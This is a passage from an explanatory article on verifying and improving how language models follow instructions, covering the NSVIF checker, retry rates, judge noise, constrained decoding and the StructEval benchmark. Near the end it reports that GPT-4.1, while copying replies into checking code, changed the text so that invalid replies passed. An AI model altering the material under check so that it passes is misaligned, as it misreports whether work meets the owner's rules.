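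Revising a reply worked better than generating five new ones, although generating new ones used slightly less computation. Writing a separate revision for each broken instruction and then merging the revisions used much more computation for a small gain. Revision also carried a small risk that the reply would no longer address the user's question, which in the worst case happened in seven more replies out of 538.

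Telling the model why it had failed each instruction made the results slightly worse. Elder and colleagues suspect that the explanations distracted the model. Some explanations may also have been wrong, since they came from a judge that was often mistaken.

### Turning instructions into formal constraints

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a more accurate checker called NSVIF. A language model first splits the prompt into constraints and writes a logical formula that relates them. For the mug prompt, the formula would require the description to satisfy the word limit, the comma ban and the rule about "steel". The formula can also include conditions, such as "if the description mentions the lid, it must mention cleaning".

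The model then writes a short Python program for constraints that code can check and, for those about meaning or tone, a question for a model judge. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas hold, then combines the results. If the reply breaks a constraint, NSVIF reports which one and how.

The researchers tested NSVIF on 820 replies to writing prompts, 391 of them valid and 429 invalid. The table compares it with other checkers, all using GPT-4.1.

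| Checker | Invalid replies accepted | Valid replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge with two examples | 347 | 2 |
| Model judge with an optimised prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Three model roles that debate | 117 | 60 |
| Logical formula, model checks each constraint | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF, with code where possible | 23 | 18 |

The simple judge accepted 81% of the invalid replies. On the F1 score, which combines how many accepted replies are valid with how many valid replies the checker accepts, it reached 69.1% and NSVIF 94.8%. Putting their error rates into the retry formula shows how much this matters. These are the chances that the reply the owner finally accepts is valid, with no limit on tries:

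| Success rate on one try | With the simple judge | With NSVIF |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 96% |
| 10% | 12% | 66% |

Retrying with the simple judge barely improves the success rate. A strict judge is better for retrying than a lenient one, because wrongly rejecting a valid reply only leads to another try. The judge with the optimised prompt rejects 44% of valid replies, yet retrying with it would raise a 60% success rate to about 90%. These estimates depend on real failures being as hard to spot as the benchmark's, many of which look correct apart from a detail such as the word count. The simple judge would probably do better on obvious failures.

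NSVIF's detailed reports also helped GPT-4.1 correct itself. The researchers chose nine prompts that GPT-4.1 had failed, each with two to ten constraints. With the reports, it produced a reply that NSVIF accepted in fewer than five rounds for every prompt. When told only that its reply had failed, it still hadn't fixed three of the nine after 15 rounds, and it took 11 rounds to fix another. The sample is small, but the result suggests that explanations help when they are accurate. Elder and colleagues' explanations may not have helped because they were inaccurate.

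NSVIF needs a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% when the same model was used as a simple judge. GPT-4o mini miscategorized at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 prompts. It might then write code that checked whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". NSVIF also doesn't treat prompts that are impossible to satisfy differently from others, so an agent that retries until it passes could retry forever.

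### Choosing among open-ended answers

Many tasks have no list of constraints that determines which answer is best. This is partly true of the mug description. A script can discard every version that breaks a rule, but it can't identify which of the rest would sell the most mugs. Generating more versions makes it more likely that one is very good, but that helps the owner only if they can pick it out.

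Repeated sampling can still show what a model is capable of. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) points out that if any sample is correct, the model has at least one path to the correct answer, which a stronger checker could make use of.

A model judge could choose for the owner, but its scores may be mostly noise. *Thomson* (2026), an August report on a family of models for legal and other professional work, describes a way to measure the noise. The developers score each answer several times and compare how much scores vary between answers with how much they vary for the same answer. If the two amounts are similar, an answer may have scored highest by chance. They also have judges score several specific criteria instead of giving one overall mark, because an overall mark involves trade-offs that judges make differently each time.

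### Restricting what the model can generate

Some rules don't need retries, because software can prevent the model from breaking them. In restricted decoding, also called constrained decoding, a developer writes a grammar that defines every permitted output. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a permitted output to zero. Banning every token that contains a comma would enforce the owner's comma rule. A grammar with four permitted labels would have prevented the invalid labels in Lim and Lim's experiment.

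Constraining a model's output as it writes guarantees the output's form, provided that the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, but not its content. A grammar can require a field called "material", but the model can still fill in the wrong material. Constraints can also make the writing worse. Software could block a third use of "steel" when the model has already written most of a sentence that needs the word. A hard stop at 100 words would enforce the limit by cutting the description off.

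*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models produce structured output from a prompt alone. The benchmark has 2,035 examples across 18 formats and 44 types of task. In some tasks the model writes structured output from a description, and in others it converts one format into another. The text formats include JSON and CSV, while the visual ones, such as web pages and diagrams, must be rendered as images before they can be judged.

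| Model | Write text formats | Convert text formats | Write visual formats | Convert visual formats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 74.0 | 65.4 | 73.2 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6 | 75.6 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 75.6 |
| o1-mini | 88.1 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0 | 81.1 | 57.0 | 65.1 | 67.0 |

For text formats, valid syntax counts for 20% of these scores, and the share of required elements present counts for the other 80%. A valid JSON file with half of the required fields would score 60, but most programs that needed the missing fields would reject it. The share of fully correct outputs could therefore be well below 76%, although the Technology Networks headline *Top AI Coding Tools Make Mistakes One in Four Times* presents the scores as that share.

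Jiang and colleagues used ordinary prompts that asked for the output between two markers, although Technology Networks also presents the study as a test of "structured outputs", a feature from companies such as OpenAI and Google that forces replies into a set format. Restricted decoding would have prevented some of the failures, including those of a small Phi-3 model that often wrote the closing marker incorrectly. It would probably help most with less common formats. Open models averaged 8.58% when writing TOML, a format for configuration files, while most models scored above 90% on JSON, CSV and YAML.

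For visual formats, syntax is again worth 20% of the score, and 70% depends on whether a model judge finds the right content in the rendered image. Restricted decoding can't ensure that a button is in the right corner or that the diagram is the right one. Some of the shortfall comes from flaws in the benchmark. Human reviewers considered 11% of a sample of the judge's questions unfair, usually because the image didn't show the answer. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may well do better.

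### Letting code do the work

Code can also perform operations that the model does badly. GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them, but it can write a Python program that counts them exactly. NSVIF accepted 81 invalid replies when GPT-4.1 checked every constraint itself, and 23 when code took over the constraints it could check. Lawsen's experiment with the Tower of Hanoi divided the work between model and code in the same way.

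Ordinary software could also do many of StructEval's conversion tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.0 on converting text formats, but standard libraries can read a YAML file and write the same data as JSON without dropping a field. The model would only have to choose the right library and handle any differences between the two formats. For the rota with Ana, Ben and Cleo, it could translate the four rules into constraints and use a solver to find a valid week or show that none exists.

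The remaining errors occur when the model copies text into the code. NSVIF accepted 23 invalid replies, all because GPT-4.1 had to copy the reply into the checking program and changed the text so that it passed. The developer can prevent this by having ordinary software copy the reply instead.

Mistakes in translating the instruction into code are harder to prevent. In one case, GPT-4o had to ignore certain lines when counting words, but it missed part of that rule and wrote code that counted the wrong text. A script repeats such a mistake on every reply, so the owner should first test it on a few descriptions they have counted by hand.
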